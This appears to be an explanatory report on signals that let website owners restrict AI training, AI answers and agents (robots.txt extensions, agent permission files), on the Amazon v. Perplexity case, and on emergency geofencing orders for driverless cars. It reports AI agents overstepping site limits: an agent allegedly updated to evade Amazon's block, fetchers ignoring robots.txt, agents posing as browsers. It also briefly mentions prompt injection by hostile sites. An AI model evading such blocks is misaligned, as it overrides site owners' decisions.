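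Small errors can cancel a preference. If an owner writes "Train-AI=n" with capital letters, the software cannot parse the line and treats every preference in it as unknown. If an owner writes "train-ai=n, train-ai=y" on one line, the last value counts, so the line allows training.

Changes are not retroactive. If the newspaper adds "train-ai=n" on Friday, the new preference does not cover pages a crawler fetched on Thursday, unless the crawler reads the new file and then fetches those pages again. This seriously limits the preference's effect on training data, because a company may keep using a copy for years.

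### The dispute over search and AI answers

The group has found it hardest to decide how to treat AI systems that fetch a page to answer someone's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. No training takes place, but the answer may leave the reader with no reason to visit the page.

Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes a dispute in the summer of 2025 over a broad category for AI use. At a meeting in Zurich that October, the IETF group turned to categories based on what a system produces, such as "ai-output", but these also drew criticism. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary and was trying to finish a minimal version, according to the IETF's minutes (2026).

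According to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), two participants at the group's Toronto meeting argued that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and hurting small publishers. They added that garbled answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes", could damage a publisher's reputation. Another participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

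Both arguments have merit. A recipe site gains little from refusing training if a chatbot can still fetch the recipe and rewrite it on demand. But a preference against all "AI use" could also cover a screen reader that describes pictures to a blind person. A narrower category, limited to answers that replace a visit to the site, would avoid much of this problem. The group's drafters have to define that distinction in terms that software can apply.

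Search was contentious because publishers fear that search engines will drop them if they refuse training. Search engines also use AI models to rank pages, so a ban on all training could make ordinary search impossible. Keller and Thomson therefore let permission for search also cover training models used only for search. A model that translates excerpts for search results still appears to fall under both categories, because it generates text. The draft requires anyone who defines a future category to explain how to resolve overlaps, but it gives no such rule for these two.

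The definition of training has also moved back and forth. In Toronto, most people in the room preferred a definition covering AI models in general to one limited to generative models. Some worried that a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. The August draft covers only generative models, but it classifies a model by how it is used rather than what it was designed for, which partly addresses that worry.

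The group also disagreed about when a recipient may ignore a preference. The December 2025 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed priorities that could justify doing so, including accessibility, research and preservation. Supporters of such a list wanted to reassure cautious libraries and universities. Opponents thought writing exceptions went beyond the group's remit. The August version has no list and leaves open when anyone should follow a preference.

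The August draft, like the April version, has a notice near the top stating that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group, in whole or in part. The group had moved its target for submitting the attachment draft from August 2025 to August 2026, and it missed the second date too.

The group met in person at the end of August, and Cooper reports that it then revised both definitions. By early November it had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, was still discussing some of the wording on training, and remained divided over AI use. 日高 (2026) reports in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* that a September draft of the vocabulary has three categories. AI観測ラボ describes the third as use in AI answers, but its inclusion in the draft does not mean that the group has agreed on it.

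Hardly anyone uses the new lines yet. On August 22, 2026, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, the only deployments were the authors' own demonstrations.

### A shortcut for training

The training opt-out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed in October is not part of the group's agreed drafts. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic describes it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A special word, called a policy token, goes in the "User-agent" line in place of a crawler's name, and the rules below it apply to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of to one crawler. The format needs no new kind of line, so software that already reads robots.txt can read it. Site owners would no longer have to maintain a list of every company's training crawler.

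The four companies have committed to support the token by 2027. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will stay in place. Microsoft is retiring an older method that uses its NoArchive and NoCache tags. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that sites relying on either tag will lose their AI opt-out on March 1, 2027 unless they switch. A site owner who opted out years ago and has not checked the settings since could therefore end up allowing the use they refused.

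The token may not cover the same uses at every company. Rijo writes that at Google it will also cover grounding for Gemini, in which the chatbot looks up pages to support an answer. OpenAI says its own commitment covers only training. A publisher may therefore be unable to use the token to refuse training while still appearing in Gemini's answers.

Cooper points out that the proposal has no equivalent shortcut for search, although its supporters include Google and Microsoft, which run almost all of the web search market. They could have made "search: yes, training: no" just as simple to write. The shortcut covers the least disputed part of the group's work and omits the uses that publishers now worry about most.

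### A reading guide that excludes nobody

The llms.txt file, often mentioned alongside these files, is a short guide for language models, not an exclusion signal. Jeremy Howard proposed it in 2024. It describes the site and links to plain-text versions of its main pages, so that a model can find the useful text without working through menus and scripts. Leaving a page out of llms.txt does not make it off limits. Marro and colleagues consider the format one of the most successful of its kind, but note that it has no way to restrict what an agent does.

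### Permission manifests for agents

Marro and colleagues propose agent-permissions.json for agents that click buttons and fill in forms. The owner places it at a standard address on the site, and can link to a different version from an individual page. An airline could write this rule for its payment form:

```
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#pay",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
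}
```

The verb is the action, and the selector identifies the part of the page, here the form labelled "pay". The modifier requires the agent to get confirmation from a human. Other modifiers can limit how often an agent acts, how many actions it runs at once, or the hours when it may act. The format therefore covers actions and rates, two of the things missing from robots.txt. It also records when the owner last updated the file, but Marro and colleagues do not describe an expiry date.

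The program that controls the agent's browser can enforce rules like this one. Guidelines in ordinary language, such as a rule against sending direct messages to users, go into the model's prompt instead, where a hostile site could try to plant its own instructions.

If the site has an API, a separate interface built for software, the file can also direct agents to it. Using an API is usually more reliable than clicking through pages, and the site can more easily monitor the agent's activity there.

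Shops, booking services and public records offices have the most to gain, because they benefit when an agent completes a task. A news site funded by advertising loses money even if the agent behaves perfectly. Agent developers have an incentive to comply if sites block the agents that don't, but this incentive depends on many sites publishing the file first.

There is little evidence so far that anyone has adopted the file. Marro and colleagues built a Python library that reads it and a tool that generates one from an owner's instructions. These show that the format works technically, but they report no adoption by websites or commercial agents in their paper.

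### Agents.txt and its claim to be enforced

Bandara and colleagues propose a different file, agents.txt, which sorts visitors by type. A short version adapted from their example looks like this:

```
[personal-agent]
allow: true
rate-limit: 50000 tokens/day

[training-crawler]
allow: conditional
license-required: true
```

Tokens are the small chunks of text that language models process, and the token limit sets how much an agent can read for free. With each request, the agent sends headers that state its name, the kind of user it represents and its purpose, such as "personal-use", "search" or "training". The server matches the stated purpose to a section of the file. Like the permission manifest, agents.txt is a proposal, and Bandara and colleagues give no figures for its use.

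They claim that, unlike robots.txt, their file "is not an honor system", because the server uses the headers to enforce it. A server could apply the training rules to every request marked "training", without a separate rule for each company, but it would still rely on visitors to label their requests honestly.

A crawler can avoid the training rules by leaving out the headers. Bandara and colleagues designed the scheme so that the web keeps working for visitors that do not send them, including every ordinary browser. A crawler without headers can therefore pass for a person. To catch it, the server would need another way to detect automated visitors, which would bring back the guesswork the headers were supposed to replace.

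If the crawler does send headers, the server has to verify that the name in them is genuine. Bandara and colleagues suggest that operators sign the name with a private key and that servers check it against a public registry. They acknowledge that this would not stop all impersonation. It would help only if servers gave unsigned requests less access and the registry kept expelled operators from returning under new names.

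Even a perfect signature would not prove the purpose of a request. A company could sign a request with its real name, mark it "personal-use", and add the page to its training data a month later, perhaps without having lied at the time of the request. The server cannot track how the page is used afterwards. The stated purpose would be reliable only if the company faced a contractual or legal penalty for breaking its word and somebody could inspect its training data.

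The reading limit has a similar weakness, because it works only if the server can tell which requests come from the same agent. An operator posing as 1,000 separate users could read 50 million tokens a day under the limit in the example. The original file also has a section that bans malicious bots, but "malicious" is not one of the purposes an agent can declare, and no such bot would declare it.

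The claim is strongest for paying subscribers. An agent acting for a subscriber would present a credential that its user obtained by logging in, and the server could withhold the article from any agent without one. This enforcement comes from the login and would work just as well without agents.txt. For training, compliance with the file would still be voluntary. Marro and colleagues more accurately describe their own file as non-enforceable by design.

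## Whether rules for robots bind an assistant acting for a person

Suppose a reader of the invented newspaper asks an AI assistant about the newspaper's coverage of the 1998 flood. The article is in /archive/, which the newspaper's robots.txt closes to crawlers in general. The reader could open it in her own browser, because robots.txt does not apply to people. The assistant opens it with a user-triggered fetcher, a program that fetches a web page in response to a particular person's request. Whether the newspaper's rule covers the fetcher depends on whether it counts as a robot or as the reader's browser.

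The robots.txt standard leaves unclear whether its rules apply to an assistant acting for a person. It describes crawlers as automated clients, which could include an assistant that fetches a page on request, but its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page.

### What the companies' policies are

OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its fetcher ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the visit. Before December 9, 2025, the documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the revised version names only the search and training crawlers. The wording "may not" leaves unclear when, if ever, the fetcher will follow the file.

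Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". In March 2026 it added Google-Agent to that group. Google-Agent covers agents on Google's servers that navigate websites and take actions at a user's request, such as Project Mariner. Digiday reports that Amazon has named Project Mariner in its robots.txt, but the entry probably has little effect on it.

Anthropic, by contrast, clarified in February 2026 that all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* found the OpenAI and Anthropic policies unchanged in August 2026 and reported that Perplexity's fetcher generally ignores robots.txt. The article also cited a count in which about 15% of identified AI fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites.

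A company can reasonably argue that an old rule for all crawlers was not written with assistants in mind. That argument fails when the owner has written "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" above the rule, because the owner plainly meant that fetcher. OpenAI's exception does not distinguish between the two cases.

### The delegation argument

The one-sentence justification that OpenAI and Google give for their policies rests on three premises: the reader may read the page, she may use a tool to read it, and using a tool does not make her reading a different act. If all three are true, a rule for robots should not stop her assistant from doing what she could do herself.

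A person may clearly read a page that a newspaper offers to everyone, but a shop can attach conditions when it gives her an account. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told its users that unauthorised agents violate the conditions customers have accepted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app runs a business on the restaurant's menu, whereas a customer who sends a neighbour to collect dinner needs nobody's permission. Muse resembles both, since it runs errands for one person at a time but Meta offers it to the public.

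The freedom to use tools matters most to people who cannot use a page without them. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers includes Read Aloud, which turns web pages into speech. If a site could forbid all software between a page and a person, it could shut those people out. But this freedom does not extend to every tool, and a site can allow tools that help people read its pages while banning tools that copy them.

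The weakest premise is that using a tool doesn't change the act. A person might compare six kettles in ten minutes, while an agent can open every kettle page in the shop. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Each visit may be as harmless as one made by a person, but the server has to handle all of them.

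Assistants also remove the audience for advertising. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests this may be Amazon's real concern, with tens of billions of dollars at stake. For a similar reason, Cloudflare has since September 15, 2026 blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with ads on domains new to its network, unless the owner chooses otherwise. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

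Readers never promised to look at a newspaper's ads, and many already block them. That is a good reason not to treat an unseen ad as a wrong done by the reader, but the newspaper doesn't have to keep serving pages at a loss. It can charge for access or refuse agents, as some sites refuse visitors with ad blockers.

An agent's speed matters more when it is buying than when it is reading. An agent that misreads "pack of 12" can order a dozen packs before its user notices. Fast software can also buy scarce goods before people can get to them. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats quickly. Each broker was entitled to buy a ticket, but the software affected everyone else in the queue.

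A site with a right to refuse automated buyers can use it to lock customers into its own assistant. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, and its experimental agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. If outside agents need a shop's consent, Buy for Me needs those retailers' consent too. The danger of lock-in is greatest with a dominant shop, whose customers can't easily go elsewhere, and much smaller with a local newspaper.

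The delegation argument therefore justifies fetching one open page for someone who wants to read it, at least where the owner has not refused that fetcher by name. It does not show that a site must accept unlimited visits or automated purchases.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court test concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can search Amazon and buy products from a user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such agents in its store. In its complaint, described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string (the text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon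 recognise and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity replied that its users were the ones accessing Amazon. In its appeal brief, quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, it compared a Comet user to a Safari user, whose shopping nobody attributes to Apple. It also argued that Amazon had no evidence of lost sales or unhappy customers from the eight months when Comet operated freely.

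On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete customer data that its agent had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order that month and threw it out on August 4.

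The appeal turned on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.

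On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

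An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), went the other way. The Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had refused it access. But the court focused on permission and assumed that the company was the one gaining access. In Amazon's case, the judges examined that assumption and decided the appeal on the question of who was gaining access.

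The ruling supports part of the delegation argument, since it treats the assistant's visit as the user's. But the court did not rule on whether Amazon had validly forbidden the visit. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access.

The reasoning about Comet does not automatically protect assistants that contact websites from their company's own machines. Google-Agent does this from Google's servers, and ChatGPT-User does it from network addresses that OpenAI publishes. Where the request comes from makes little difference for an open newspaper page, because the Ninth Circuit held in an earlier case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, that scraping public data is not access "without authorization". It could make a large difference inside a customer's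 account.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for AI agents. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, arguing in a brief that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

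Amazon then shifted towards contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove this, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

Contract claims could succeed even if the computer-access claims do not. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, hiQ won on computer access at the appeals court, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

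Amazon's terms bind its customers, and in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue the people who use the Assistant. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether they were allowed to visit each site, but he sees why the law might support Amazon's clearly stated refusal. Suing customers would be unattractive for a shop, so Amazon is more likely to block the agent, as it did with Muse.

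### Three hard cases

A traveller asks an assistant to find the quietest hotel in Lisbon, and it opens 500 pages of a review site. Google says that its fetchers "typically make a single request on behalf of a user", which does not describe this case. The software, not the traveller, chose which pages to open. If 1,000 people ask similar questions in a day, the site receives 500,000 requests, and people may never see most of the pages. After the first few pages, the assistant is acting as a crawler and should follow the rules for crawlers.

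A music fan asks an agent to check every morning whether tickets are on sale. Three months later the agent is still checking, although the fan has bought a ticket elsewhere and forgotten the task. One page a day puts very little load on the site, but nobody is waiting for the answer, so the agent has time to read robots.txt and tell the fan if the site refuses. Google's category of user-triggered fetchers already includes repeated fetching of this kind, since it covers Feedfetcher, which collects news feeds. A standing task should at least have an end date, after which the agent has to ask the user again.

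The question is harder when one agent delegates to another. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a weekend away, the assistant passes the job to a travel company's agent, and that agent uses a third company's program to check prices. The hotel can see only the third company. Cloudflare has proposed a header that would pass an operator's identity and its intended use of the content through such intermediaries. This would help the hotel see who is behind a visit, but Cloudflare's example does not include what the woman asked for. A program that cannot trace its visit to a particular person's request has no basis for claiming that person's freedom to browse, and should follow the rules for robots. It should also obey any limit placed on the agents before it, because otherwise a company could evade a refusal by hiring another company's agent.

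### Where to draw the line

Three possible tests are whether a person is paying attention, how many pages the agent opens, and whether it changes anything.

| Request | Human attention | Pages opened | Changes anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one article aloud | Yes | 1 | No |
| Find a quiet hotel | Only to the answer | 500 | No |
| Check daily for tickets | Usually none | 1 a day | No |
| Order a kettle | Perhaps at checkout | A few | Yes |
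| Book a trip through other agents | Little | Unclear to the hotel | Yes |

A rule based on human attention would come closest to what advertisers pay for, and it would protect a person listening to an article. But a website can't detect whether anyone is listening. An agent working in someone's browser may send the same identifying text as the browser itself, as the "user-present" test profile used by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues does.

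Volume is easier to measure, and it directly affects the cost of running a server. A site could allow, say, 20 pages per request, but any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and an operator could split a large job into small ones. Volume is also irrelevant to a purchase, since an assistant can spend $2,000 with a single click.

The clearest test is whether the agent changes anything. Placing an order or cancelling a booking affects the site and other customers, so a site has a stronger claim to decide whether agents may do it. The test does not help a newspaper that loses its readers to an agent that only reads.

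The newspaper and the shop need different tests, but a workable rule can combine them. A fetcher should obey any line that names it. It should also obey the general rules for crawlers when it chooses many pages itself or works while nobody is waiting, but it may ignore them to open a page its user picked. For purchases and other changes, an agent should respect a site's refusal, with competition law as the remedy if a dominant site uses refusals to protect its own assistant. Tools that only make a page accessible to a disabled user should be exempt from refusals aimed at AI agents.

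An assistant that obeys the rule will sometimes decline to open a page that its user could open by hand, as Anthropic's policy already requires of Claude-User. The rule also depends on agents identifying themselves, which at present can get them blocked. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested 555 merchant sites with two programs that openly declared they were automated. At 105 of the sites, including 43% of the travel sites, neither program could read even the home page. An agent that passes for an ordinary browser may get in where one that identifies itself would not, so sites that want agents to identify themselves will have to let some of them in.

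## Road closures and emergency orders to driverless vehicles

A road authority can close a street to everyone, while a website owner can often only ask machines to stay away. A driverless car receives notice of a closure before reaching the barrier only if someone has recorded it as data and the car's operator uses that data. A highway department knows about planned resurfacing days ahead and can publish the closure in a feed, but a fire chief at a gas leak has only minutes and needs to directly reach the companies that operate the cars.

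### Planned closures

The main American format for roadworks is the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the US Department of Transportation developed with road agencies and companies. Suppose that, some days after the invented gas leak, the gas company closes the northbound side of Mill Street to replace the broken pipe. A shortened record might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "Feature",
  "properties": {
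    "core_details": {
      "event_type": "work-zone",
      "road_names": ["Mill Street"],
      "direction": "northbound"
    },
    "start_date": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z",
    "end_date": "2026-12-09T01:00:00Z",
    "is_start_date_verified": false,
    "vehicle_impact": "all-lanes-closed"
  },
  "geometry": {
    "type": "LineString",
    "coordinates": [[-121.500, 38.580], [-121.500, 38.584]]
  }
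}
```

The times are in universal time, so the closure runs from nine in the morning to five in the afternoon in California. The coordinates trace the closed stretch of road. Each record covers one direction of travel, so closing the southbound side as well would take a second record. Optional fields give the status of each lane, any reduced speed limit and whether workers are present.

The line ending in "false" means nobody has confirmed that the work has begun. Crews start late when it rains and sometimes finish early. A car that relies on the planned hours alone may make a needless detour, or drive into a lane the crew closed ahead of schedule.

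A feed's record of a closure is only a notice, since the road is closed with or without it. American road agencies publish these feeds voluntarily, and no federal rule requires a driverless car to read them. The Department of Transportation keeps a registry of feeds, but the number of feeds is a poor measure of coverage, since a state can publish its freeway roadwork and omit every city street. The successor format, Connected Work Zones, builds on the same kind of record and is a more formal standard, but it does not require anyone to publish.

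European road authorities mostly use DATEX II, a format that traffic control centres developed to exchange information with each other. It covers accidents and sudden closures as well as roadworks. An authority can mark a closure record "mandatory" or "advisory", which is the closest any of these formats comes to a field for legal force. EU rules require road authorities to share the closure data they hold through a national access point, and a 2023 amendment to the directive on intelligent transport systems sets deadlines for digitising some of the missing data.

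In England, councils close roads by making a traffic regulation order, a legal document they have traditionally written in prose. A digital traffic regulation order records the authority, place, restriction, times and any exemptions as structured data. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require authorities to supply this data.

The digital order sets out what the law allows, which may not match what is happening on the road. A temporary order can last up to 18 months and may authorise a closure that the contractor needs for only three nights. A car that treated the road as closed for all 18 months would avoid an open road for over a year. The operator therefore also needs the works record, which in England comes from Street Manager, a government service that councils and utilities use to plan street works.

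| Format | What a record describes | Duty to publish | Duty on vehicles to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Zone Data Exchange (US) | Roadworks and their effect on lanes | None at federal level | None |
| DATEX II (Europe) | Closures, roadworks, incidents | EU rules cover data that authorities hold, with deadlines for some new data | None |
| Digital traffic regulation order (England) | The legal restriction itself | Ministers have power to impose one | None |

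The freeway incidents that led to Waymo's November recall involved closures of this kind. On November 17, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2025 draft of the state's current rules defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete.

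The order barred one company from every freeway in the state because its cars could not reliably keep out of a few closed lanes. Better closure data might allow a narrower restriction, but only if the feed listed the right lane and the crew kept to the published hours. A car would still have to recognise the cones when the feed was wrong.

### California's emergency geofencing message

California has given officials the power to contact driverless car companies directly in emergencies. The legislature acted after public safety officials in San Francisco raised concerns, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In January 2023, the city's transportation authority described a series of 911 calls about stalled driverless cars, some of which blocked traffic for hours. That August, cars run by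 Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, blocked emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck.

The resulting law, section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, took effect on July 1, 2026. It uses the term "emergency geofencing message" for an order to leave or avoid an area. Any "emergency response official" may send one to a manufacturer, and the definition of that term, in the text on FindLaw, is open-ended. A patrol officer can send a message without a supervisor's approval. This saves time, but a company may receive messages from thousands of people it has never dealt with.

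The power covers only emergencies, which the section defines as sudden, unexpected occurrences that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. That includes a burst gas main but not a marathon planned months ahead, so a city that wants to keep robotaxis off the marathon route has to close the road in the usual way or ask the companies to cooperate.

Officials may use "commonly available communication methods". The section does not list them, but a phone call or an email would seem to qualify, so a small fire department can use the power without buying software. Because the section does not prescribe a data format, a company's software may be unable to process the message automatically, and somebody at the company may have to read the email and draw the area on a map by hand. The section also does not prescribe any proof of origin, so the company has to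 work out whether the caller is really a dispatcher.

The message can identify the location by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. An address or intersection is only a point, and the section does not require the official to give a radius. If the fire department in the gas-leak example writes "Mill Street and Third Avenue", one company might keep its vehicles out of just the junction and another out of the surrounding ten blocks. The department would do better to give the 300-metre radius or name the boundary streets.

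The official must also state an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it later.

The process won't work smoothly until officials and manufacturers have exchanged contact details and procedures. After an official gives notice that they want to use the power, the manufacturer has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A fire department that gave notice on the day the law took effect could have waited until mid-August for that information.

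The company must also run an emergency phone line that connects officials within 30 seconds to the remote staff who can stop or move a car. When a single car is blocking a fire station entrance, the phone line is more suitable than a geofencing message, which suits a whole fleet. Most passenger vehicles must carry a voice link to the company. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link requirement but not from the geofencing provisions.

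A closed freeway may force driverless trucks onto roads where they are not normally allowed. The California State Assembly notes that they may use local streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less when first responders direct them there. According to the DMV's explanation of the draft, a detour may still lie outside the conditions a truck can handle, and the truck may then have to stop.

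### Two minutes to issue a direction

The manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" within two minutes of receiving the message. This limit does not include any delay between the official's decision to send the message and the manufacturer's receipt of it. The section sets no deadline for the cars to clear the area.

Official descriptions have blurred this distinction. According to the DMV's explanation of its April 2025 draft, a manufacturer would have to certify that its fleet "shall leave or avoid" the area within two minutes. The draft regulation, quoted in a letter from San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025), required only that the manufacturer direct the fleet to do so within that time. When the final rules came out a year later, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks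 and Transit* (2026) announced that any vehicle inside the zone "must exit", that no others may enter, and that violations might lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A fire chief who read only the announcement could expect the vehicles to be gone two minutes after sending a message.

The rules are stricter about permanent boundaries. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their approved area and conditions. The approved area can be built into the software and tested before the cars carry passengers, but an emergency area may appear around a car that is already there, so companies could not always keep a promise to leave every emergency area within two minutes. The state could still require companies to measure how long their cars take to leave, or set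 a target that most cars must meet.

The DMV also dropped a rule about when an area reopens. Under the April 2025 draft, an area would have stayed closed until the agency that requested the closure cleared it. SFMTA, writing jointly with the city's police and fire departments, objected that clearing each closure would take up dispatchers' time. It preferred the statute's rule that a closure expires unless an official extends it. Others told the DMV that the draft went beyond the statute, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the department changed it in December 2025. The change became final after two more rounds of comment, which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates to December 2025 and early 2026.

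Both approaches fail if a busy official forgets to act. Under the draft, the streets around the gas leak could have stayed closed to robotaxis for days after the crew went home. Under the statute, cars may return at 16:00 while firefighters are still working. Returning too early is more dangerous, but cars near a fire crew can at least use their cameras, whereas a forgotten closure may go unnoticed. A company could reduce the risk by contacting the department ten minutes before a closure ends, though the section does not require it.

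### From the decision to the last car

The gas leak timings below cover a slow case and a fast case. In the slow case, the dispatcher writes an email and a company employee enters the area into the company's software by hand, using the full two minutes. In the fast case, the dispatcher fills in a prepared form that the software reads. Both cases assume that the last car starts next to the leak and averages 15 kilometres an hour in traffic, and that its route out is 450 metres long because streets do not run in straight lines from the centre.

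| Step | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Commander decides and dispatcher writes the message | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Message reaches the company | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Company directs its fleet | 120 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Car receives the direction and plans a route | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Car drives out of the area | 108 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Total | 363 seconds | 153 seconds |

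If the commander decides at 14:00, the last car leaves at about 14:06 in the slow case. The company meets its legal deadline at 14:04, while that car is still next to the leak. Other cars can also enter before the direction reaches them. If one robotaxi crosses into the circle every 40 seconds, about six enter in the slow case and one in the fast case.

Halving the legal limit to one minute would save at most 60 seconds. A shared data format could save more, because it would shorten both the company's work and the dispatcher's. It would help even more with several companies, because a dispatcher who had to phone three in turn, at a minute each, would reach the third two minutes after the first. By June 2026, six companies had received permits to test without a driver in California, although only Waymo could deploy a driverless service.

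None of these figures includes cars that cannot drive out, which may happen because a fire engine has boxed them in or a passenger has left a door open. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when the traffic lights went dark, and a message to leave is of little use to a car that has already stopped. The DMV's draft would have required companies to describe how many people they had to retrieve stopped cars, where those people were and how quickly they could respond. The department removed these details after companies argued that they vary with circumstances. Even a range of response times would have been useful to a fire department.

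SFMTA also found that the draft required backup networks for the link between the company and its cars, but no comparable safeguards for the links that emergency responders use to reach the company. In a large emergency, when phone networks are busiest, the connection between the dispatcher and the company may be the most likely to fail. The draft also did not require companies to submit data showing how often they met the 30-second standard.

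### Austin, the federal letter and Texas

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance in Austin on March 1, 2026. The ambulance was heading to a mass shooting downtown and was blocked for about a minute, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Local emergency medical officials said this did not affect the overall response.

That minute is half the time California gives a company to pass on a geofencing message, so an official who sent one after seeing the blockage would probably have been too late. A message could have prevented the incident only if somebody had sent it when the first reports of the shooting came in and the area had included the street where the car stopped. Ambulances come from stations and hospitals well outside the scene, so a circle around the shooting does not protect their whole route.

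Waymo has since expanded what it calls its "Avoid the Area" zone for emergency alerts. A larger zone makes cars more likely to stay out of an ambulance's way, but people trying to get away from a shooting may have to walk further to find a ride. Doubling the radius from 300 to 600 metres increases the area from about 0.3 to 1.1 square kilometres. In Austin the company chose the size of the zone, whereas California's law lets officials specify it.

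Waymo declined to attend a public meeting about the incident on April 29. It said it had already briefed more than 15 city officials and given them a confidential account of the lessons it had learned. The private briefings may well have helped the fire department, but other cities could not use them to check whether the new zone would have kept the car off that street.

Shepardson (2026), in *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*, reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies in the July 8 letter to deal quickly with interference with first responders and gave them until the end of the month to explain how. Human drivers who obstruct an emergency can face fines or jail, but Axios found it unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same conduct. The agency had not opened a safety investigation at that point. Waymo's November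 recall dealt with one part of the problem, officers who direct traffic by hand.

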